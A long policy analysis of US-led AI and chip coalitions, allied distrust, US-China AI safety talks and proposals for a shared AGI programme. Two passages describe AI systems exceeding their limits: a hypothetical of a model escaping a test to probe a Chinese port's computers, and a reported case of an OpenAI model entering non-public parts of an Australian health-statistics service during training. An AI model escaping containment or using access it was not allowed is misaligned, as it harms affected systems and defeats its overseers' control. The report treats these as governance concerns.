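Most American allies will accept US leadership on chips and minerals because nobody else can sell them the best chips, but they are much less willing to let Washington set their rules on AI. Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia and India have signed both the founding Pax Silica Declaration and the San Francisco Declaration. The EU has apparently signed only the first. Canada has signed neither and is an observer, according to Azattyq Asia's *Pax Silica или WAICO* (2026), a Russian-language report from the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL.

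### The deals of 2025

In the autumn of 2025 the United States signed "Technology Prosperity Deals" with Britain, Japan and South Korea, which are non-binding memorandums on AI, quantum computing and several other fields. Each commits CAISI to work with the partner's AI institute on measurement and standards.

The deals were part of larger bargains over trade and investment. American companies announced about £31 billion of investment in Britain around the time of the signing. Japan had promised to invest $550 billion in the United States and South Korea $350 billion, largely to get US tariffs on their goods down to 15%. It is therefore hard to tell how much of their enthusiasm was for American AI and how much was for lower tariffs.

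Two of the three relationships soon ran into trouble. In December 2025 Washington suspended the British deal, complaining of slow progress on trade issues, including food standards and Britain's digital services tax. A month later Trump threatened to raise South Korea's tariffs to 25% because its parliament had not yet approved the investment agreement. But British and American testers examined Kimi K3 together in July 2026, so their technical cooperation survived the trade dispute.

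Australia's main agreement, from October 2025, concerns critical minerals, which it has and American manufacturers need. India's absence from the first Pax Silica group came as a shock in New Delhi, according to the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, because India had already signed technology agreements with the United States, Japan and Australia. New Kerala's *US Shifts AI Strategy* reported that Helberg called India a "highly strategic potential partner" and denied that trade tensions had kept it out. The timing casts some doubt on his denial, since India joined in February 2026, less than three weeks after Trump announced a deal to cut its tariffs.

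### Why the EU joined

The EU's members disagreed about joining Pax Silica. Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* reports that Germany, Italy and the Netherlands firmly supported joining and wanted Europe to present a united front to Washington. France and several other members asked who would run the pact, and whether it could restrict the EU's freedom to set its own export controls and screen foreign investment. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact* reports that France had called the pact colonisation.

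The Commission answered these doubts by limiting what it agreed to. Its mandate, as described in Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission to have EU join US*, states that joining leaves the EU's regulatory autonomy intact. In return, the Commission was to seek American confirmation that the EU could buy advanced semiconductors "without any export restrictions".

The Commission based that request on the EU-US joint statement of August 2025, which it read as a guarantee of access. Under the statement, the EU intends to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, after which the United States "will endeavor to facilitate" the exports. The Council gave final approval to the wider trade deal in June 2026, according to SEMI Europe's *June EU Policy Brief* (2026), but the United States has only promised to try,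 so it can still refuse a licence.

Member states' ambassadors approved the mandate without discussion on 3 June, as Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US ‘Pax silica’ initiative* (2026) reported. The same day, the Commission presented measures to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology. On 12 June, the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. Three days later, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, protested that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut* (2026).

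The Commission signed anyway, while the models were still unavailable. According to Adnkronos' *EU, ‘Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today’* (2026), Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier explained that Europe had to ensure the security of its semiconductors. The decision to sign is good evidence of how much chip supply matters to Brussels. Europe could replace an American model far more easily than Nvidia's chips.

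The Next Web describes two views of the decision. Supporters say that Europe cannot make enough advanced chips by itself, so it does better to shape the rules from inside. Critics say that it has tied itself to American technology and export controls in exchange for a place in a group that Washington set up. So far the supporters have the stronger case, because the EU has accepted no binding duty. The critics may still prove right if the San Francisco working groups write firm rules and the EU accepts them largely unchanged.

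### Allies and clients

Early in 2026, when the EU was still a guest in Pax Silica, the Elcano Institute argued that the initiative sorts countries into allies and clients. Allies help build the technology, and they and the United States come to depend on each other for parts, money and security. Clients can buy chips, models and services, but under rules that Washington sets and can change. In a crisis, allies should be served first. Elcano expected Washington to keep the client market as large as possible because sales of older chips help pay for the next generation.

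Several partners have the industrial strength to be allies in this sense. Japan leads in ultra-pure materials and critical machinery, South Korean firms make most of the advanced memory, and the Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced lithography. Elcano also reports that Britain attracted $23.6 billion of venture capital in 2025, as much as France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain combined.

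But the same country can be an ally in chip manufacturing and a client for AI models, and its role in chips does little to secure its access to models. Japanese chemicals and Dutch lithography machines are essential to making the chips that Anthropic uses, but in June 2026 Japanese and Dutch users lost access to its models along with everyone else abroad. Ally status is insecure even for chips. Elcano listed Singapore among the allies, yet the Commerce Department put new licence requirements on it in November.

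Allies also bear costs that the United States has partly spared its own companies. Under American pressure, ASML stopped selling its advanced machines to China, and South Korean firms limited memory sales to China and upgrades to their factories there. Washington has meanwhile allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips in China, which Elcano sees mainly as a concession to Nvidia's chief executive. The Dutch government will find it awkward to defend ASML's lost sales while American companies are allowed to sell to China.

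### Reasons for distrust

Trump's treatment of allies had begun to damage the idea of a common front well before Pax Silica. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported in June that his tariffs had slowed talks about a united response to China, and that Europe and China were talking more. He was also taunting Canada about becoming an American state, and in October he broke off trade talks with it over a television advertisement.

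The Greenland dispute was worse. In January 2026 Trump threatened eight European countries, including Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, with new tariffs unless Denmark agreed to sell the island. He withdrew the threat within days, but he had shown that he would use economic pressure to demand an ally's territory. A government that relies on American AI for its tax system or hospitals has to consider what a future president might demand for keeping that AI running.

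Europe already depends heavily on American computing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 70% of the European cloud market, according to the research firm Synergy. Many European companies would therefore be running an American model on an American cloud, and they might lose both at once if Washington ordered a cut-off.

The United States and the EU also disagree about who may regulate American technology companies. In December 2025 the EU fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million under its law on online content. The US government then barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed that law, from entering the country. The EU's AI Act is one of the few binding laws on advanced models and would be a natural basis for a joint safeguard, but the administration is unlikely to help enforce the act while treating European digital law as an attack on American business.

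Helberg called digital sovereignty, the effort to build or control technology at home, "backward and counterproductive", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). He prefers "innovation sovereignty", in which countries build on technology from trusted partners instead of duplicating investment, as Brussels Report explains. He has a point about waste, since 27 national attempts to copy Nvidia would probably all fail, but his advice depends on a reliable supplier. Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser, told a panel that after the Anthropic decision much of the world would lean towards Chinese open-weight models, at least at the margin.

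Polls suggest that voters share the unease. In a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries in spring 2025, a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, against 53% for the EU and 27% for China. In a European Council on Foreign Relations poll that November, only 16% of EU citizens regarded the United States as an ally. Both polls predate the Greenland crisis and the June cut-off, and neither included a question about joining an American AI coalition. Governments can cooperate with an unpopular partner, especially on something as obscure as chip supply, but a treaty that needed parliamentary approval would be harder to pass.

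### The draft letter on choosing sides

In August 2026 the State Department was preparing a letter to test its partners' loyalty. Reuters obtained a draft addressed to the 35 signatories of the June statement on AI opportunity, who include Pax Silica members and some other countries. According to the Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, the draft says that signing the Pax Silica Declaration is a commitment, more than a "membership subscription". It also says that "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and tells countries to "choose deliberately".

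The draft would bar Pax Silica members from joining "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The obvious target, though the draft does not name China, is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in July. A country that joined both would lose its place in the American coalition. The passages Reuters quoted cover only membership, so they would not stop a signatory from buying Chinese chips or running a Chinese model. But the American official who spoke to Reuters doubted that a country could be a trusted partner in one "technology ecosystem" while joining an initiative that promoted the other.

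Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both the American and Chinese groups, and it did so within about three weeks. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* explains that the country cannot supply the technology it wants by itself. Both of its national supercomputers use Nvidia's H200 chips, and the first was delayed by the wait for an American licence. *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Alekeyev, 2026) reports that the country's national language model, AlemLLM, came from a partnership with the Chinese company 01.AI.

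The State Department had not sent the letter by 9 November, according to Alekeyev, so the 35 governments have had nothing official to answer. The department had refused to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents", and the wording may still change. But the pressure may have started in private. Azattyq Asia cites a report that Paul Kapur, the US assistant secretary of state for the region, visited Astana in late August and objected to Kazakhstan's double membership. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan and the United States Discussed Prospects for Developing an Enhanced Strategic* (2026) dates Kapur's meeting with the foreign minister to 12 August. If both accounts describe the same visit and the government's date is right, he raised the matter two days before the leak.

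Kazakhstan has not commented on the letter, but it has kept working with China. Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026) reports that the two countries' academies of sciences agreed on 18 August to build an AI platform for research. President Tokayev then told China's state news agency that Kazakhstan's approach to fair AI access was in line with Beijing's. Uzbekistan, which has joined WAICO but not Pax Silica, was more open about its position. Presidential aide Bobur Khodjaev said American companies had the most advanced chips and models, China had much cheaper open models, and "we would like to have access to both."

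Washington has reasons to hesitate. Kazakhstan supplied 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors in 2025, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). Kazakhstan's published summary of the WAICO agreement includes no commitment to share data, compute or controlled technology. Helberg himself said in January that minerals and chip manufacturing raise "different levels of sensitivity". A rule based on that distinction could let Kazakhstan sell uranium to everyone but deny the most sensitive technology to any state that shared it with China. Such a rule would protect more than a ban on joining an organisation and have fewer drawbacks.

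For the closest allies, the ban would change little. The Commission told EconoTimes that the EU had not received a formal invitation to WAICO by 23 October (*EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica as It Plans Up to Seven AI*, 2026). But these allies might still dislike Washington deciding which other bodies they may join. The political scientist Ian Bremmer called Pax Silica "good" and "overdue" in GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world’s AI alliances?* (2026), but questioned whether governments should bet on Trump's policies when these "might not have staying power".

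### Protests in the Philippines

Membership in Pax Silica can provoke opposition at home, as it has in the Philippines. The government has agreed to develop an industrial hub under the pact in New Clark City, about two hours from Manila. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that more than 70 organisations have formed a network against the hub and that tens of thousands of people have protested. The government estimates that the hub will use up to 90 million litres of water a day, enough for about 600,000 people at 150 litres each. Opponents also fear that it will strain the electricity supply and displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people.

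The protesters' complaints are mostly about land, water and power, so they would probably object to a Chinese or Philippine hub of the same size. Residents of rich countries object too. San Francisco and Oakland both temporarily banned new data centres in October. Still, the project carries an American name, so its opponents can blame a foreign country, and some of them have demonstrated outside the US embassy. If the coalition puts its mines and factories in poorer member states and most of its AI in richer ones, politicians in the poorer states could win votes by promising to leave.

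### A coalition of middle powers

Allies who distrust Washington could try to work together without it. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made the best-known case for this at Davos in January 2026, urging middle powers to act together so that larger ones could not dictate to them. On AI, he said Canada was cooperating with other democracies to avoid having to choose between dominant states and giant cloud companies.

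The most ambitious version is a joint effort to build advanced AI. Adrien Abecassis, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed one in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), in which countries other than the United States and China would pool their money, researchers and compute. The members would control the resulting models, so no American order could switch them off. The countries that might take part have the talent and wealth. Bengio works in Montreal, Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and the combined economies of the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada are about as large as America's.

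US allies lack the compute for a joint training run because little of the world's compute is outside the United States and China, and American companies own part of what is. The EU is planning up to seven AI "gigafactories", but it doesn't expect to choose the consortia that will build them until early 2027. The Commission has described gigafactories of about 100,000 advanced chips each. At that size, all seven together would hold fewer chips than the United States approved for sale to China in six months of 2026, though the European chips should be better. The gigafactories will also have many users, so a joint training run would get only a share of their capacity.

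Europe's record with chips is not encouraging either. Elcano puts total investment under the EU's chip policy at barely €80 billion, spread across competing national schemes. Germany offered Intel more than €10 billion to build a factory, but the company cancelled the project. A coalition of middle powers would have to pool its money much better than the EU has, and it would still need to buy most of its chips from Nvidia, subject to US export law.

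A cheaper plan would be to adapt open-weight models to local languages and public services and run them in members' own data centres. These models would give the group less protection against the most capable new systems, and reliance on Chinese models would worry its members' security services.

Middle powers might do better to bargain jointly with Washington than to compete with it. Elcano counts more than 50 points in the chip supply chain where one region controls over 65% of the market, and several of them are in Europe, Japan and South Korea. Threatening to withhold those supplies would be dangerous, because much of the equipment contains American technology and Washington could retaliate. But the same governments could agree to sign stricter chip controls only if Washington guaranteed uninterrupted access to models already in use, a guarantee that would also suit the UAE. Washington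 would find this demand harder to refuse if ten governments made it together.

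## Do US talks with China help or hinder a coalition?

US talks with China have so far done little to help or hinder a coalition. During 2026 the two governments agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other about serious incidents, but they announced no limit on AI development that allies would have to accept or match. American chip sales to China have probably hurt allied unity more than the talks have, because Washington approved the sales while allied companies were still giving up Chinese customers at its request.

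### The incident channel of September 2026

The AI talks grew out of trade negotiations. Shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit in September, economic officials from both countries met in New York and discussed early warnings of AI threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was negotiating with Vice Premier He Lifeng, and the US side proposed that each country notify the other of significant incidents. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that China had confirmed AI was discussed.

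Each government then published its own account of the visit. The Chinese foreign ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House also announced the dialogue and the channel. The Chinese ministry expects the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as well, which might matter more than the AI channel if an incident looked like an attack. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought regular contact between officials could stop problems from escalating.

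The two governments described the dialogue differently. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had chosen the term "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese ministry still calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the leaders had also agreed to work together to prevent the misuse of AI. That account comes from the Chinese side, and Wang did not explain what would count as misuse.

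The channel is mostly undefined. By mid-November neither government had said who would staff it, which incidents they must report or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Suppose an American model escaped from a test and began probing the computers of a Chinese port. Beijing might mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack if Washington waited to report it until it understood the cause. But reporting every suspicious event at once would send Beijing many false alarms and reveal a good deal about American weaknesses. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries need shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond.

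### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent raised expectations in a speech on 10 November, when he said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such exchanges would resemble the work of the international network of AI institutes, but with America's main rival. China's public summary of the dialogue had included neither subject.

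Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but it didn't describe the guardrails or say which government had announced them. This is weak evidence of an agreement, partly because BigGo Finance is a news aggregator. It also reported that the leaders had agreed to maintain their trade truce, whereas Reuters thought a decision on the truce would probably wait until their next meeting in December.

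Other coverage that day stressed disagreement. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). These positions are compatible with a minimal understanding between the two countries. Trump objects to global rules, but a private arrangement with Xi would leave him free to interpret its terms.

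The understanding on military AI became public a day later, when Bessent described it on American television. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, includes two versions of what he said. The broader version is that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the narrower is that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that picked its own target would violate the broader version but probably not the narrower one.

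These reports are based only on Bessent's account, so Beijing may not have accepted either wording. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. There is a precedent in the November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon (China Focus, *The Window Before the Workarounds*, 2026). But that agreement covers one decision that everybody can recognise, whereas there is no agreed definition of a "major" operation.

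| Point | Who has stated it | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both governments | Agenda, and even its name |
| Incident channel | Both governments | Staff, reporting threshold, response |
| Joint prevention of misuse | China's foreign minister | What counts as misuse |
| Exchange of testing methods | US treasury secretary, as an expectation | Which methods, and who would exchange them |
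| "Minimum guardrails" | One press report, with no government named | Everything |
| Humans in military decisions | US treasury secretary | Which decisions, and how to check |

It is also unclear whether the November exchange took place as a separate meeting. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, the governments had not announced a separate date for it.

### Chip controls as a bargaining tool

While officials worked on safety, US chip policy moved back and forth. In August 2025 the administration let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of some AI chips in China in return for 15% of the revenue. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) reports that Trump first demanded 20% and settled for 15% after negotiating with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

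Two months later, on 30 October 2025, the US and China each suspended a restriction in exchange for the other's, as TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025) reports. The US suspended its "affiliates rule", which had extended its controls to unlisted subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. China suspended its retaliatory restrictions on exports of rare earths, the metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

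That December, Trump allowed sales of the more capable H200, with a 25% share for the US government, according to Townhall's *Is Trump’s Deal With China a Model for American Statecraft?*, a favourable opinion column. The column argues that staying in the Chinese market keeps the United States at the centre of the industry, and that leaving would speed up China's own chip development. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argues instead that Washington got little in return and that China did not even want the chips. In May 2026 the Commerce Department went further and cleared Nvidia to supply Chinese technology firms, which one security expert called "a complete own goal" in AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'*.

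On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened policy again by restricting China's access to advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Domestic politics may explain the timing as much as strategy does, because Huang had resigned four days earlier in a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy. Beijing denies the allegation. Bessent said afterwards that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them. If he is right, China has received far fewer than the nearly 900,000 chips that Washington approved for sale in six months of 2026.

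Just Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy* describes American export controls as changing from a narrow security tool into a broader tool of trade policy. This shift makes the controls harder for allies to copy, because a government can hardly defend a ban on security grounds when the United States will lift a similar ban in exchange for a quarter of the sales proceeds.

### China's alternative to Pax Silica

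China is recruiting partners too. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and it launched a year later. Its members include Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan. Like the founding Pax Silica Declaration, WAICO appears to impose few obligations.

China can offer these partners technology they can use without permission. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing courting other countries with open-source AI in the same weeks that it was opening a dialogue with Washington. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 18 November Xi asked APEC economies to coordinate more closely on AI. So Beijing has been able to talk to the United States and work on building its own group at the same time.

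China reacted with hostility to the San Francisco Declaration. The state newspaper Science and Technology Daily accused the signatories of "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain" and said their own companies would lose markets if they excluded China. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning made a milder appeal for international cooperation the day after the signing, according to EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026). Xi still met Trump four days after the signing. A US-led supply-chain coalition evidently does not prevent China from discussing safety with the United States, at least while the coalition's duties remain this light.

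The dialogue makes Washington's demands on other countries look inconsistent. If the State Department sends its draft letter on choosing sides, Kazakhstan can answer that the United States also discusses AI with China. American officials could reply that talking to a rival is different from joining its organisation. The distinction is fair, but it would be more persuasive if WAICO required more of its members.

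### Should the allies unite first?

The argument for uniting first is that China can otherwise play one country off against another. If Japan and the Netherlands keep selling what the United States withholds, Beijing has less reason to make concessions. A partial model is CoCom, the committee through which Western countries coordinated controls on exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) finds such controls harder to achieve against China, which trades with the allies far more than the Soviet Union did.

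On this view, when talks begin before the allies agree, we should expect weak terms and attempts by China to win over individual members. Both happened in 2026, but a simpler explanation for the weak terms on safety is that Trump did not want strong ones. Before the September summit, he said he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). Even a fully united alliance could not have obtained limits that its own leader opposed.

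The United States does not seem to have planned its November moves to unite its allies, although the timing at first suggests it did. Ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, Commerce tightened the chip rules the next day, and Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November. But the declaration contains no common position on AI safety for Trump to take to the meeting, and the new chip rules also hit Singapore, which had signed the declaration the day before.

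Uniting allies before talking to China makes more sense for chips than for incident warnings. Controls on chipmaking equipment fail if one supplier drops out, so the suppliers need an agreement before Washington can use the controls as leverage with China. A warning about an escaped model is useful even if only two countries share it, and waiting for 25 governments to agree on its wording would leave everyone less safe.

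### Could a US–China agreement come first?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, would start with an agreement between the United States and China. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty to halt progress towards AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The halt could last decades, until researchers know how to build such a system safely.

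Scher and colleagues propose a treaty governed by an executive council, with the United States and China as its first members. They start with these two countries because a halt by only one would not last. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody else did, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up.

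The treaty would limit how many calculations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), can be used to train a model. Members would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and would have to approve and monitor those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Smaller runs would need no approval. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the upper limit, so the treaty would cap new models well below today's frontier. People could keep using existing models.

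To enforce the limits, members would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and put them all in monitored sites. Nobody could keep chips outside these sites with more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to these sites. The treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms can make up for less computing power. Interviews and whistleblower protections would help detect violations of the research limits.

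Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to follow once the two leading powers agree. The two powers would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and could impose sanctions on states that refused. The behaviour of smaller states gives this some support. Kazakhstan joined both the American and Chinese groups within weeks. The EU signed Pax Silica, largely to protect its supply of chips, while Washington was still blocking its access to Anthropic's models.

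But the treaty would need some allies from the beginning. Most advanced chips are made in Taiwan on Dutch machines, so neither the United States nor China can track new production without help from the Taiwanese and Dutch governments. The council could add states with that kind of leverage, though Scher and colleagues want few parties to have the power to change the treaty. An ally might reasonably refuse to open its data centres to inspectors under rules that China had helped to write and the ally had not.

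China would also have an equal place on the council and could wreck the treaty by leaving, so the result would not be a US-led coalition in the ordinary sense. This hardly matters to people who mainly fear extinction, since a jointly led halt would protect them as well as an American-led one. But the treaty would replace the coalition that others want, in which a group of democracies develops advanced AI together.

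If the two powers were ready to lead such a halt, they should have agreed in November on at least a shared definition or the outline of a limit. The leaders discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen, according to BigGo Finance, but did not go into what it means. American officials now use the term for all AI, which makes it almost useless in a treaty, because a ban on "super intelligence" would cover spam filters. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist, so this does not refute them, but it suggests that the incident channel is a long way from their first step.

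### Salib's argument for pressure

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026), by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, offers a way to create that will in Beijing. If both countries slow down equally, the one that is behind stays behind. Salib and Goldstein argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington must be ready to threaten something worse, which they call throttling.

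The obvious way to hold back China's AI industry is to restrict its trade in chips and the equipment to make them. Suppose China is six months behind. Without pressure, it can refuse a slowdown and hope to overtake. If refusing would cut off supplies it needs and leave it three years behind, China has much more reason to accept a slowdown that preserves the six-month gap. Washington would give up the restrictions in exchange for China's agreement to slow down. Salib and Goldstein were writing after the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has made China's participation a condition of a pause.

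The United States has a large advantage in compute, and Huawei cannot replace Nvidia soon. But using that advantage is risky. In October 2025, after Washington extended its blacklist, Beijing restricted rare earths, and both sides backed down. Before trying again, the United States would need stockpiles of those materials or other suppliers. Threatening to withhold Nvidia's H200 chips would also have little effect if Chinese companies are hardly ordering them. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment, memory and rented computing power would probably hurt China more, and Washington depends on allies to restrict the first two.

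Pressure would also work only if Beijing believed that Washington would stop throttling once China complied, and would slow its own developers too. American officials have given it little reason to believe either. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The November chip rules must look to Beijing like an attempt to stay ahead, since Washington made no public offer of a mutual slowdown alongside them.

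### Is Washington bypassing its allies?

Critics of the bilateral deals fear that Washington will settle matters that affect its allies with Beijing and tell the allies afterwards. Bauerle Danzman argues that deal-making is displacing American policy on technology competition. In a 2025 podcast, Lawfare raised the possibility that selling chips to China would damage the group of countries that had worked to restrict China's access to them. If the critics are right, Washington should relax controls in exchange for money or trade concessions after allies have borne costs for those controls.

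The chip decisions of 2025 fit that prediction well. The Treasury was to receive a share of Nvidia's Chinese sales, while ASML received nothing for the sales it had given up. The Shenzhen summit fits it less well, because Washington tightened its controls just before the meeting and Trump did not raise the limit on what China can buy. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a hug, but the dispute over chips remained. The danger of a deal that harms the allies remains, because the two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December and their truce expires on 10 January 2027.

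On safety, the talks bypassed allies, but the allies lost little. Britain already receives more sensitive warnings from the United States than China is likely to. Other allies have less assurance of being warned. In June 2026, during internal training, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics, though the company found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. An incident line between Washington and Beijing would not help Australia in a case like that.

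The US could fix this by promising its allies what it has promised China. It would have to decide which incidents to report and how quickly, which would also give the Chinese channel the threshold it lacks. If the allies then agreed on what each would do after an alert, such as disconnecting a model or suspending a test, they would have a joint safeguard, and Washington would have a tested procedure to propose to Beijing.

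## How would a shared AI programme work?

No government has publicly proposed a shared programme, so the worked-out designs come from researchers. The philosopher William MacAskill describes the most detailed one, "Intelsat for AGI", in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It is named after a US-led satellite consortium and comes with a draft treaty, though MacAskill warns that the specifics are "almost certainly off-base". *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership of allied governments and companies modelled on the F-35 fighter programme. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving development to companies and letting people and governments worldwide buy shares in them.

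| | Intelsat for AGI | Allied partnership | Open global investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine founding governments; others may buy in | The US, allied democracies and leading companies | Anyone who buys shares |
| Money | Governments first, then outside investors | Governments, companies and large investors | Mostly private investors |
| Who decides | Governments, with votes based on equity | The US, after consulting its allies | Company directors, within American law |
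| Data centres | Half in the US, half in other founding countries | In the US | Spread abroad where security allows |
| Check on the US | Founders' consent, split model weights, kill switches | Allies can leave | Foreign shareholders and assets abroad |

Only Intelsat for AGI clearly counts as a shared programme, because several governments would both pay for it and vote on what happens to the model. In Belfield's partnership, the allies would pay but the US government would make the decisions. Under Bostrom's plan, a foreign government would have the influence of a shareholder, which may be very little.

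### Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill wants one project to have a monopoly on developing AGI, at least for a while, without any single country controlling the result. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The nine founders would be the Five Eyes countries plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The Five Eyes already share secrets, and the other four are essential to the chip supply chain.

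Taiwan is even more essential, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. Taiwan could buy in as "Chinese Taipei", perhaps at a reduced price in exchange for chip factories. The project would then depend on Taiwan for most of its chips without giving it a founder's rights.

The United States would own 52% of the project and the other eight founders 15% between them, and each would invest in proportion to its share. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", half divided equally and half by population. The remaining 23% would be sold in stages to other governments, companies and individuals. On current trends, MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the project raised that sum in these proportions, the United States would pay $520 billion and the other founders $150 billion, or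 about $19 billion each on average. Someone would also have to cover the 10% that countries in good standing receive without investing.

Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. The draft treaty sets the limit at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, a thousand times the ceiling in the US–China treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. A member could exceed it only with the project's approval, and under oversight to check that the new model could not meaningfully automate AI research. The project would hire one or more existing developers, such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. The aim is a lead long enough for the project to slow down or pause at a dangerous moment without a rival overtaking it.

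Countries that stayed outside the project but gave up frontier training would be in good standing. They would get cheap but restricted access to the models, trade in AI products, and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would cut off AI-related trade with all other countries.

The United States' reasons for joining would include shared costs, foreign talent and first claim on the newest chips. Allies could also threaten to withhold lithography machines or close their markets to American AI. MacAskill admits that many such threats look unlikely now, but thinks they would become more credible if governments believed AGI was close. The chip supply is probably the strongest reason, since the other founders would contribute less than a third as much money as the United States.

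A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, an earlier report by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, objected that a multilateral project could hardly stop the technology from spreading. MacAskill replied that a monopoly makes the weights easier to secure and that governments can protect them better than companies do. This is reasonable if the alternative is several private developers, but it fails if the alternative is a purely American project, as he partly concedes, because nine governments have more insiders who could leak than one does.

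### Who would win the votes?

With 52% of the votes, the United States could settle most questions alone, because these need only a simple majority. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. These decisions include which company builds the AI, what limits to put on the values its developers give it, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights.

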